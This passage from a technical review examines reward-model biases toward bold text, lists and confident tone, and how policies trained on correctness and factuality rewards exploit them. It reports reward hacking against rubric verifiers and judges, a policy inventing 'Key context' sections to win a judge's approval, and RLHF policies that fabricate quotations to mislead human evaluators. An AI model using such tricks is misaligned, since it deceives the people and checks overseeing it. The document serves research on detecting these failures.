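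The two models that produce written judgements, GPT-4 Turbo and an 8-billion-parameter critic, favoured every cue in the table, including bold text and emojis. Writing a judgement did not prevent this preference in either model, and it may not in newer judges such as NVIDIA's, which also write out their reasoning. Those judges are much stronger, though, and may well do better.

### Links and invented references

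A link is only partly style. It gives the reader somewhere to check a claim, so removing it makes an answer less useful, and preferring the version with the link could be reasonable. But the results vary widely by model, from 27% for ArmoRM to 87.25% for GPT-4 Turbo.

None of these figures show whether a model scores an answer higher for citing a source that does not exist. Testing that would require scoring the same claim with a real source, an invented source and no source. The Pasteur answer, for example, cites a history of medicine. If the book exists but credits Fleming, the answer should score lower with the reference than without it. A correctness head has no access to the book, so its score could only reflect whether the reference looks plausible.

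### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues also tested how easily a format bias can enter a reward model. They selected 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback in which one answer scored clearly higher than the other. For the baseline, they deleted the samples that contained the format being tested. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one was labelled as better. A single-score reward model trained on the baseline preferred lists in 51% of test pairs and bold text in 57.5%.

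| Biased pairs added | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

If the percentages refer to the full 71,600 pairs, about 500 examples were enough to produce an 88% preference for bold. About 100 were enough for a clear preference for lists.

The design exaggerates how fragile ordinary training is. After the deletion, the model could learn about bold text only from the added pairs, and bold won in all of them. In a normal dataset, bold answers sometimes lose, and those cases would work against the bias. More generally, a model can learn a cue from few examples when no other data contradicts it. Correctness labels could easily lack such counterexamples for a rare kind of answer, such as a confident false claim in a specialist field.

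Policies exploited these biases under every method that Zhang and colleagues tried, from best-of-n to reinforcement learning. For DPO, they sampled five answers to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it on the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. The model already used a lot of bold text and lists before training, and it used more afterward with every reward model, even the baseline, which had only weak biases.

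The effect was stronger when the policy kept producing new answers for the reward model to score. In iterative DPO, the policy trains on one batch of prompts, then generates the answers for the next batch. One round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO with 60,000, and later rounds increased it. PPO, in which the reward model also scores new answers throughout training, ended with more formatting than ordinary DPO. The reward models in these runs were trained on deliberately biased data and gave one overall score, so the results show how a known bias spreads but don't measure how biased a typical correctness head is.

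Finally, they tried to remove the bias by giving a reward model two outputs. They trained one to correlate with the number of bold words or list items, and penalised the other, meant for quality, for any such correlation. This cut the win rate for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. The model's score on RewardBench's reasoning section rose from 85.1 to 89.7. Deleting every pair with formatted answers also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the training data and lowered the reasoning score to 81.4.

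The method requires counting the cue, which is easy for bold words but harder for assertiveness. The sentence "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin" is highly assertive, yet it contains no word such as "certainly" or "definitely". A developer would need another model to score the tone, and that model would make its own errors.

### What is known about ArmoRM's separate heads

The library *reward-lens* includes a small set of probes for these biases. Its author ran them on ArmoRM and on Skywork-Reward, a single-score model, and reported the results as Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the version with the cue scored higher.

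| Cue | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |

On this evidence, ArmoRM rewards a confident tone and formatting while Skywork-Reward penalises both, but each figure comes from only two pairs of answers. If the library divides the average gain by the standard deviation of the gains, two pairs produce a $d$ of 2.40 whenever one gain is about 1.8 times the other, whether the gains are 2 and 1.1 points or 0.02 and 0.011. A standard significance test on two such gains gives a p-value of about 0.18. The library's author also treats these effect sizes only as an indication of direction and recommends larger sets of probes.

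It is even unclear whether confidence raises or lowers the score. In a second analysis, *reward-lens* extracts a direction in the model's features that separates confident from less confident text, adds it to the features of an answer and measures the change in reward. Adding the confidence direction raised Skywork-Reward's score by 0.77 per unit, which contradicts the first result. Adding a hedging direction raised it by almost as much, 0.71 per unit. Opposite properties should not have the same effect, and the most likely explanation is that both directions also contain something else that raises the score, such as fluent wording.

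Results for ArmoRM are also inconsistent across studies. Its score rose with an appended confidence number and, in two pairs, with the confident wording, but it fell in about 70% of the pairs in which Zhang and colleagues kept an affirmative tone. The edits are different, because an answer can open with cheerful agreement and then hedge its factual claims. The results therefore don't support a general claim that ArmoRM rewards confidence, and the claim about confident factual wording rests on the smallest of the three tests.

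All these figures are for ArmoRM's combined score. The gate applies the same head weights to both versions of an answer, so the higher score for bold text must come from the heads. The increase could come from the correctness head, the helpfulness head or several heads at once.

The library provides one indirect clue by comparing the directions in the model's features that correspond to helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. It uses the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosines ranged from 0.341 to 0.954 for ArmoRM and from 0.534 to 0.917 for Skywork-Reward. An edit that moves the features along one direction moves them almost as far along the other if the cosine is 0.954, and about a third as far if it is 0.341. Some of ArmoRM's attributes are therefore more independent than others, but none of the four is unrelated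 to the rest, and a style edit that affects one will often affect several.

Correctness scores may be especially vulnerable to changes in style. The gap between ArmoRM's scores for better and worse answers was small overall and smallest for pairs about correctness, averaging 0.02, compared with 0.08 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety. If style added 0.02 to the score of the worse answer, it would cancel the average advantage of the more correct one.

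None of the studies in this section reports how the correctness head, or any other single head, responds to an edit. Testing this would take little work, because ArmoRM already computes all 19 outputs every time it scores an answer. Someone could run the existing 200 bold pairs through it again and record each output separately. About 90 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The pairs should include answers checked against gold labels, to show whether false claims also get the bonus.

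Such a test should also use newer reward models, because all the results here come from models that date from 2024 or earlier. *reward-lens* appeared in 2026, but both models it examines are from 2024.

### Safety scores and a positive tone

Safety has its own version of the problem, because a polite or cheerful answer can sound harmless whatever it contains. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, audited two single-score reward models from OpenAssistant, one before and one after training on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers for 19 features. The researchers then fitted a regression,

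$$r = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_\tau + \text{error}$$

where $t_\tau$ is 1 if the answer has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the answers to one prompt have in common.

Training on preferences about safety seems to have shifted weight from style towards substance. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training to 2.09 after it, while the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. After training, an answer labelled harmless scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with the same other features, which is about a seventh of the model's whole range.

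These are coefficients from a regression, and the model has no safety head. They also depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels. If GPT-4 Turbo was more likely to label an answer harmless because it was polite, some of the 2.09 points are due to politeness.

As part of the audit, Revel and colleagues also had Mistral 7B rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone with the same meaning, and kept the pairs whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness had not changed. The reward model matched the human preference on 74% of the dataset and 71% of the rewritten pairs.

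Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model switched to favoring the rejected answer rose by a factor of 1.13 when the answer people preferred became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected answer became more positive. (The paper's text attributes the second figure to the preferred answer, but its notation and argument point to the rejected one.) These effects are small, since a factor of 1.13 would raise a 10% chance of a switch to only about 11%.

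Some of the drop from 74% to 71% may have nothing to do with tone. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers equally helpful and equally harmless in 73% of the pairs, and the reward model often gave both nearly the same score. Almost any rewrite could reverse the ranking of such a pair. A random sample of 1,600 pairs can also differ from the full dataset by a percentage point or two. Rewriting each answer twice, as in RATE, and comparing the two rewrites would help separate the effect of a positive tone from the effects of Mistral's other changes.

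## What policies learn when they are trained on correctness and factuality rewards

A reward bonus for bold text or stated confidence matters in training only if a policy discovers it and gets more reward from it than from being right. Zhang and colleagues showed that policies readily exploit a planted format bias under both best-of-n and DPO. In most of the training runs below, the reward was meant to measure correctness or factuality, and a separate measure gave some idea of what the policy had learned.

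### Separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, the method closest to training on an attribute head. The policy, T5-large, answered ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked three kinds of error in its answers: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that were wrong or unsupported by the passages; and missing information.

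Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error, each with its own backbone, whereas ArmoRM's heads share one. The factuality model also received the source passages as input, so it could check claims against them.

The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons), the factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer once. Leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, an answer earns

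$$R = 0.3 \sum_{\text{sub-sentences}} r_{\text{rel}} \;+\; 0.5 \sum_{\text{sentences}} r_{\text{fact}} \;+\; 0.3\, r_{\text{comp}}$$

Annotators found fewer factual errors in the answers of a policy trained with PPO on this reward than in those of a policy trained on overall preferences. They also rated its answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. So a learned factuality reward can make answers more factual, at least when both the annotators and the reward model have access to the source.

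Wu and colleagues varied the weight of the relevance reward while keeping the weights of the factuality and completeness rewards fixed, and found that the balance between the three mattered a great deal.

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

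The relevance and factuality columns give the share of sub-sentences or sentences that the reward model passed. When relevance had less weight, the policy wrote longer answers that drew more on the passages.

The formula may explain this. If the policy copies a true sentence from a passage, and neither of the sentence's two sub-sentences helps to answer the question, the reward rises by 0.5 for factuality and falls by twice the relevance weight. The net change is −0.3 when that weight is 0.4, −0.1 when it is 0.3, and +0.1 when it is 0.2.

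When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward altogether, the policy copied large amounts of text and its average answer length rose from 102 to 179. The share of sentences that passed the factuality check fell from 0.825 to 0.771. But the policy collects the factuality reward once per sentence, so what counts is the total. If sentences kept the same average length, that total changed by a factor of

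$$\frac{179 \times (2 \times 0.771 - 1)}{102 \times (2 \times 0.825 - 1)} \approx 1.5$$

The policy would have earned about half as much again for factuality while a larger share of its sentences failed the check.

Trained without the factuality reward, the policy instead answered directly, without using the passages, and made up much of what it wrote. Only 64% of its sentences passed, compared with 73.5% before reinforcement learning.

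These scores come from the same reward models that Wu and colleagues used for training, so they could be too high where the policy had learned to exploit those models' errors. As a partial check, the researchers read 30 sets of answers from the three weightings, and 24 fitted the pattern in the table. The factuality model agreed with annotators on 77.8% of sentences, and its mistakes were often on sentences that rephrased a passage instead of copying it. If it wrongly flagged some of those sentences as errors, copying also received more reward than rephrasing. The researchers did not measure whether the answers became more assertive.

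### Rewards that check each claim

A developer can reward the share of claims that are true, so that a policy doesn't get more reward for every extra sentence. VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking method, splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each one, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. Both versions of the Pasteur answer should fail this check whatever their tone. But if the step that extracts claims skipped hedged sentences, a policy could keep doubtful claims from being checked by hedging them.

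When the reward is the share of claims that are true, a policy can raise it by making fewer claims. Suppose one answer makes 12 claims, 9 of them true, and another makes 3 claims, all true. The first gives the reader three times as many facts but scores 0.75, while the second scores 1.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to close this loophole when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with VeriScore. With $F$ true claims out of $T$, their reward is

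$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{judge prefers the answer})$$

The second term rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. The table shows the first two terms for the example above, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Reward | 9 true of 12 | 3 true of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $F/T$ | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| $F/(T+1)$ | 0.69 | 0.75 |
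| $F/(T+1) + 0.01\log(1+F)$ | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| $F/(T+1) + 0.1\log(1+F)$ | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The extra 1 in the denominator narrows the gap, but the shorter answer still scores higher until $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.06. The preference term can also reverse the order. With $\mu = 0.1$, the longer answer would score 0.79 and the shorter one 0.75 if the judge preferred only the longer answer to the original model's.

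A policy rewarded for detail can also raise its score by adding facts that are irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, the policy answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues trained separate policies on different combinations of the three terms. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's.

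| Reward | Share of claims true | True claims per answer | Other claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Truth only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Truth and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Truth and preference ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

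The policy trained on truth alone gave answers with more true claims than before, so it had not simply learned to say less. It lost to the original model more often because some of those claims had little to do with the question. Adding the detail term made this worse, even though both factuality measures improved.

The model trained by Chen and colleagues did say less at an earlier stage, before reinforcement learning. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest share of true claims. This raised the share of its claims that were true to 55.9%, but its answers contained only 17.5 true claims on average.

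Most of the improvement in factuality is probably real, because the final evaluation used a different claim extractor and verifier from the ones in training. But the evaluation used the same general method and no human fact-checkers. The win rates are less certain, since GPT-4o may have some of the formatting preferences that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4 Turbo.

A policy can also avoid errors by being vague, since a general statement is less likely to be false than a precise one. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares VeriScore with a yes-or-no factuality reward based on retrieved documents. In one example, the policy trained on VeriScore gave general advice, while the one trained on the yes-or-no reward kept its answer specific. This fits the incentive to be vague, though it is only a single example.

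### Rubrics that reward coverage

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) found a larger conflict between completeness and accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A typical criterion is "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". A language model, the verifier, marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

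In both medicine and science, one policy was trained with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Training used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers as the verifiers, using the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while the strong verifier agreed on about 92% in each field.

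To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the verifier had started to mark as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly met criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly met criteria}}$$

With the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The strong verifier also led to better results on HealthBench, an outside test that uses medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians. The score of the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the score of the one trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and declined very little afterward.

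Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each criterion that the weak verifier wrongly credited, and sorted the explanations into three categories. The verifier had accepted part of a compound requirement in 36.0% of cases, credited something the answer only implied in 34.6%, and accepted a related concept or a match on the general topic in 29.4%. These results suggest that the verifier was not responding only to style. However, GPT-5.4 was asked which structural requirement the verifier had failed to enforce, so an answer that persuaded the verifier by its tone would still have ended up in one of these categories.

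### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A stronger verifier did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without one. The table shows their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

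| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on content that an answer should include and only 3.6% on criteria that required the judge to check for errors. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the content criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, and its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which went from 25.6% to 60.4%, so training did not simply make answers sound more certain.

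The fall in factual correctness may not mean that a larger share of the policy's claims were false. The instructions for judging without a rubric based the factuality rating on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 15 claims has one or two false ones and gets about a 5. An answer 2.8 times as long has 42 claims, about four of them false, and gets a 3. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the same prompts over training and found that answers that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with meeting those criteria (−0.01).

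Four false claims are still worse for a patient than one or two. But this failure comes from rewarding volume, and the judges preferred the shorter answers partly because they were instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one.

The two kinds of judging also give conflicting results on factual accuracy. Under the rubric, the trained policy met slightly more of the criteria about correctness, such as containing no medically incorrect statements (39.1%, up from 36.2%). This is hard to explain if its answers contained more false claims, unless judges with a long checklist look less carefully for errors or the change is just noise.

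The ratings also fell on HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and other faults, but the declines were smaller. The factuality rating fell by 0.42 instead of 0.85, and the overall rating by 0.24 instead of 1.02. Because this comparison used the same policy, it doesn't show that training a new policy on better rubrics would prevent the decline. Each configuration also had only one training run.

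### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and measured how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right], \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)$$

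Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, then $\Delta$ is −0.3. A value near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97. When the weak verifier supplied the reward, $\Delta$ peaked midway through training and then levelled off or fell, at about the point where the panel's score stopped improving. The weak verifier's own score kept rising, so a developer who relied on it would have trained for too long.

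But $\Delta$ measures progress towards the rubric, not towards the truth. With the strong verifier, $\Delta$ kept improving until the last checkpoint, yet when the panel judged without a rubric, it rated that checkpoint's answers worse than the untrained model's. $\Delta$ can therefore show when a verifier has stopped being useful, but not when a rubric omits something important.

### A judge with the right answer in front of it

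Giving the judge a reference answer should make the reward much harder to exploit, but it does not fully prevent exploitation. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a failure found by accident in a study of when models should decline to answer. The study trained each of four models on four reward mixtures, for a total of 16 runs. For factual questions, GPT-4o compared the policy's answer with the reference answer and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

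In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. At around step 400, its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had not trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95%, and its accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to about 95%. The other 15 runs looked normal.

The policy had not learned the answers. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its responses correct, but only 6.7% of all its responses contained the reference answer. The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, but its table gives it as a share of all responses. GPT-4o accepted about 47 responses, and 40 of those did not contain the reference answer. The untrained model did slightly better, with the reference answer in 8.0% of its responses. Su doesn't explain why the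 judged score on this sample was so far below the 95% on the training curve.

Matching text is a crude test, because a response can give the right answer in other words, or mention it and then reject it. These cases probably do not account for 40 of the 47 responses. Chance variation in the judging does not explain them either, since GPT-4o gave nearly the same results in five repeated runs.

The policy had settled on a particular style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained a made-up section labelled "Key context", compared with at most 13%. It also used more bold text and lists and wrote longer responses. The invented context sections add claims as well as formatting, so a judge may have accepted an answer because false background made it look well supported.

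To isolate the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o add headings and lists to responses without changing their answers, then judge the responses again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and the scores of two normal runs rose by about as much. The exploiting policy's score on SimpleQA also rose, from 31.3% to 41.3%, but its score on HotpotQA fell by 4 points. When a GPT-5 model did the rewriting, the untrained model gained 14.7 points on SimpleQA, while the exploiting policy lost 1.3.

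The rewriter may have changed more than the structure, so this is weaker evidence that GPT-4o rewards structure than it looks. GPT-4o has far more factual knowledge than Qwen3-4B and could have corrected some wrong answers while rewriting them, just as it corrected typos in the film reviews that Reber and colleagues used. A rewriter with more knowledge would correct more answers, which could explain the larger gains with GPT-5. Counting the responses that contain the reference answer before and after the rewrite would show whether this happened.

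Su then replaced the long grading prompt, full of examples and special cases, with a five-line one that tells the grader to judge only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem has not come back in many later runs. This is encouraging, but the original failure was rare. If one run in 16 fails on average, 20 later runs would all look normal 27% of the time even with the old prompt.

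Rewards of this kind can also work as intended. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that Llama, OLMo and Qwen models got better at recalling facts on held-out questions after reinforcement learning on factual questions, with a language model comparing answers by meaning. These models started with 21% to 30% accuracy on Natural Questions. Qwen3-4B started with about the same accuracy on HotpotQA and was trained with a similar reward, but it learned a formatting trick.

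### Planting the cue on purpose

When a policy exploits an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell which cue was responsible. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen cue. They tested four cues separately: particular words, a set format, blessing phrases and self-praise.

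The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Its total reward kept rising while the rubric score without the bonus levelled off or fell. Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The policy did not learn to produce the rewarded cues in the other two runs, which were blessing phrases in an instruction-following task and a set format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the policy rarely produced these cues on its own, which fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues.

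The policy seems to have begun exploiting a cue sooner when the cue was more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues computed an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, where a value above 1 means the cue was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. In the instruction-following task, exploitation began at step 116 for particular words (odds ratio 1.09), step 301 for format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). If this pattern holds, a policy should discover a bonus for confident wording early when its confident answers are usually its better ones. The pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on only six successful runs.

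One experiment did plant a reward for certainty words. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B on trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The main reward was +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and +0.2 for anything else. A second reward counted how many of 11 expressions, such as "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt", appeared in the response:

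$$r_{\text{conf}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of listed expressions used}}{11},\; 0.5\right)$$

If the user suggests Louis Pasteur, "Yes, it was Louis Pasteur" scores 1.09, and "Absolutely, yes, that is definitely right" scores 1.36. The formula is so crude that "I'm not sure" gets a certainty point for containing the word "sure".

Both the agreement and the certainty words were therefore built into the reward, but a change in the model's calibration on other questions would have been emergent. Sahoo tested for this on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, using the probability the model gave its chosen option as its confidence. The expected calibration error was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance (permutation test, p = 0.38). A control model trained on correct answers had an error of 0.099,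 which was not significantly different from 0.103 either (p = 0.41).

This is a null result, as Sahoo acknowledges, despite the word "collapse" in the title. It doesn't show that rewarding certainty words is harmless. Training was short, and the original model did not follow the wrong suggestion in two of the three examples Sahoo inspected. The test also measured the probabilities of the letters A to D, not the wording of the model's answers, so a policy could add "definitely" to every sentence without changing those probabilities. Counting the certainty words in responses before and after training would have shown whether the policy had learned even the rewarded behaviour.

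### How the designs compare

| Study | Source of the reward | Separate measure | Cue isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Learned models for three attributes | Human annotators with the passages | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Claim checker with web search | GPT-4o's preferences | None |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Model judge with a rubric | Three stronger models, with and without the rubric | None |
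| Su | Model judge with the reference answer | Text match with the reference answer | Format, in part |
| Wang and colleagues | Model judge plus a planted bonus | Rubric score without the bonus, and benchmarks | Words, format, blessing phrases, self-praise |
| Sahoo | Word lists | Probabilities on MMLU options | None, since agreement earned reward too |

Only Wu and colleagues used a learned factuality score, and they tested it under favourable conditions, with the source passages in the input. An ordinary correctness head has less information. Unlike the judges in the other studies, it also does not follow a grading prompt or write an explanation, so a style that misleads GPT-4o may not affect it.

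None of these experiments shows that a policy learned an assertive tone because a correctness or factuality reward favoured it. The runs with planted bonuses show that a cue can make a policy change its style in ways that lower quality, but the "tone" rewarded in those runs was the use of a blessing, not confidence. The closest evidence on confidence still comes from Leng and colleagues' PPO runs, which used single-score reward models and had the policy state its confidence as a number.

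A direct test would be to train two policies on ArmoRM's correctness head, using questions with known answers. One policy would receive the head's score for its answer as written. The other would receive the score for its answer after a separate model had rewritten it in a neutral tone, with a check that the claims stayed the same. If only the first policy became more assertive, and neither became more accurate, the increase in assertiveness would have to come from the effect of tone on the score.

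## Do trained models become better at misleading human evaluators?

A policy that exploits its reward model does more harm if the same tricks also work on people, because developers who check the answers themselves will then think the policy has improved. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models better at misleading people. People approved many more wrong answers after RLHF than before it. But a later check of the code found that the reward models for one of the two tasks had no way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which changes what the result means.

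### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined which option was right.

The second task uses APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. Each test runs a program on one input and checks the output. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

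Llama-2-7B answered the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote the programs. Both were fine-tuned on examples of the task, then trained with PPO on one of three rewards.

| Task | Reward in training | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Task-specific: imitates people's evaluations of single answers with their arguments | Learned score for each answer |
| QuALITY | General: learned from 38,716 preferences on Chatbot Arena | Single-score reward model |
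| APPS | 1 if the program passes the two simplest tests, otherwise 0 | Programmed check |

The task-specific reward is the closest of the three to a correctness head, because it is based on people's judgements of whether individual answers were right. The programming reward is modelled on how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The two-test reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63).

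The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online and 10 students with Python experience. Readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage on the screen. Students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. They rated their confidence that each answer was right, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

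Most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so under the time limit the readers could only search the passage for relevant parts.

### How many wrong answers they approved

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve. The table shows the results for the task-specific reward as counts out of 100.

| | Approved before training | Not approved before | Approved after training | Not approved after |
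|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong answers | 41 | 59 | 65 | 35 |
| 100 right answers | 55 | 45 | 48 | 52 |

The false positive rate is $41/(41+59) = 41\%$ before training and $65/(65+35) = 65\%$ after it. The second row is an estimate based on the evaluators' overall error rates, assuming half of the answers were right. After training, evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones and made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

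| Reward | False positive rate | Rise (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Rise in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 41.0% to 65.1% | 24.1 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 6.0 |
| QuALITY, general | 46.7% to 70.2% | 23.5 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 9.4 |
| APPS | 29.6% to 47.9% | 18.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 14.3 |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved 59% more of the wrong answers on QuALITY and 62% more of the wrong programs. The policies barely improved at either task.

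The other columns suggest that the false positive rate rose because evaluators became more lenient towards wrong answers in particular, not towards all answers. Every extra approval raises the approval rate, but it raises the error rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right. If half of the answers were right, the figures for the general reward imply that approval rose by about 17 points for wrong answers and only 2 points for right ones.

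The false positive rates in each run come from about 100 questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained policy's answers, although the programming result, which comes from only ten evaluators, is barely significant (p = 0.049). The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the errors.

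As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the gold labels. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The increase in misleading answers therefore came mainly from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the answers misled people

Both the untrained and trained policies invented evidence for their answers to the QuALITY questions, but evaluators found the trained policy's inventions more convincing. In one example that Wen and colleagues class as fabrication, the trained policy supported its choice with long quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained policy also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. It argued for one option throughout, whereas the untrained policy sometimes switched from defending one option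 to defending the other.

None of this depends on a firmer tone. In the example with the statistics, both versions open with "I think Answer B is right." Invented quotations also add false claims to the answer, so they are more than a surface cue. But a scorer without the passage cannot tell them from real ones, just as it cannot check the reference in the Pasteur answer.

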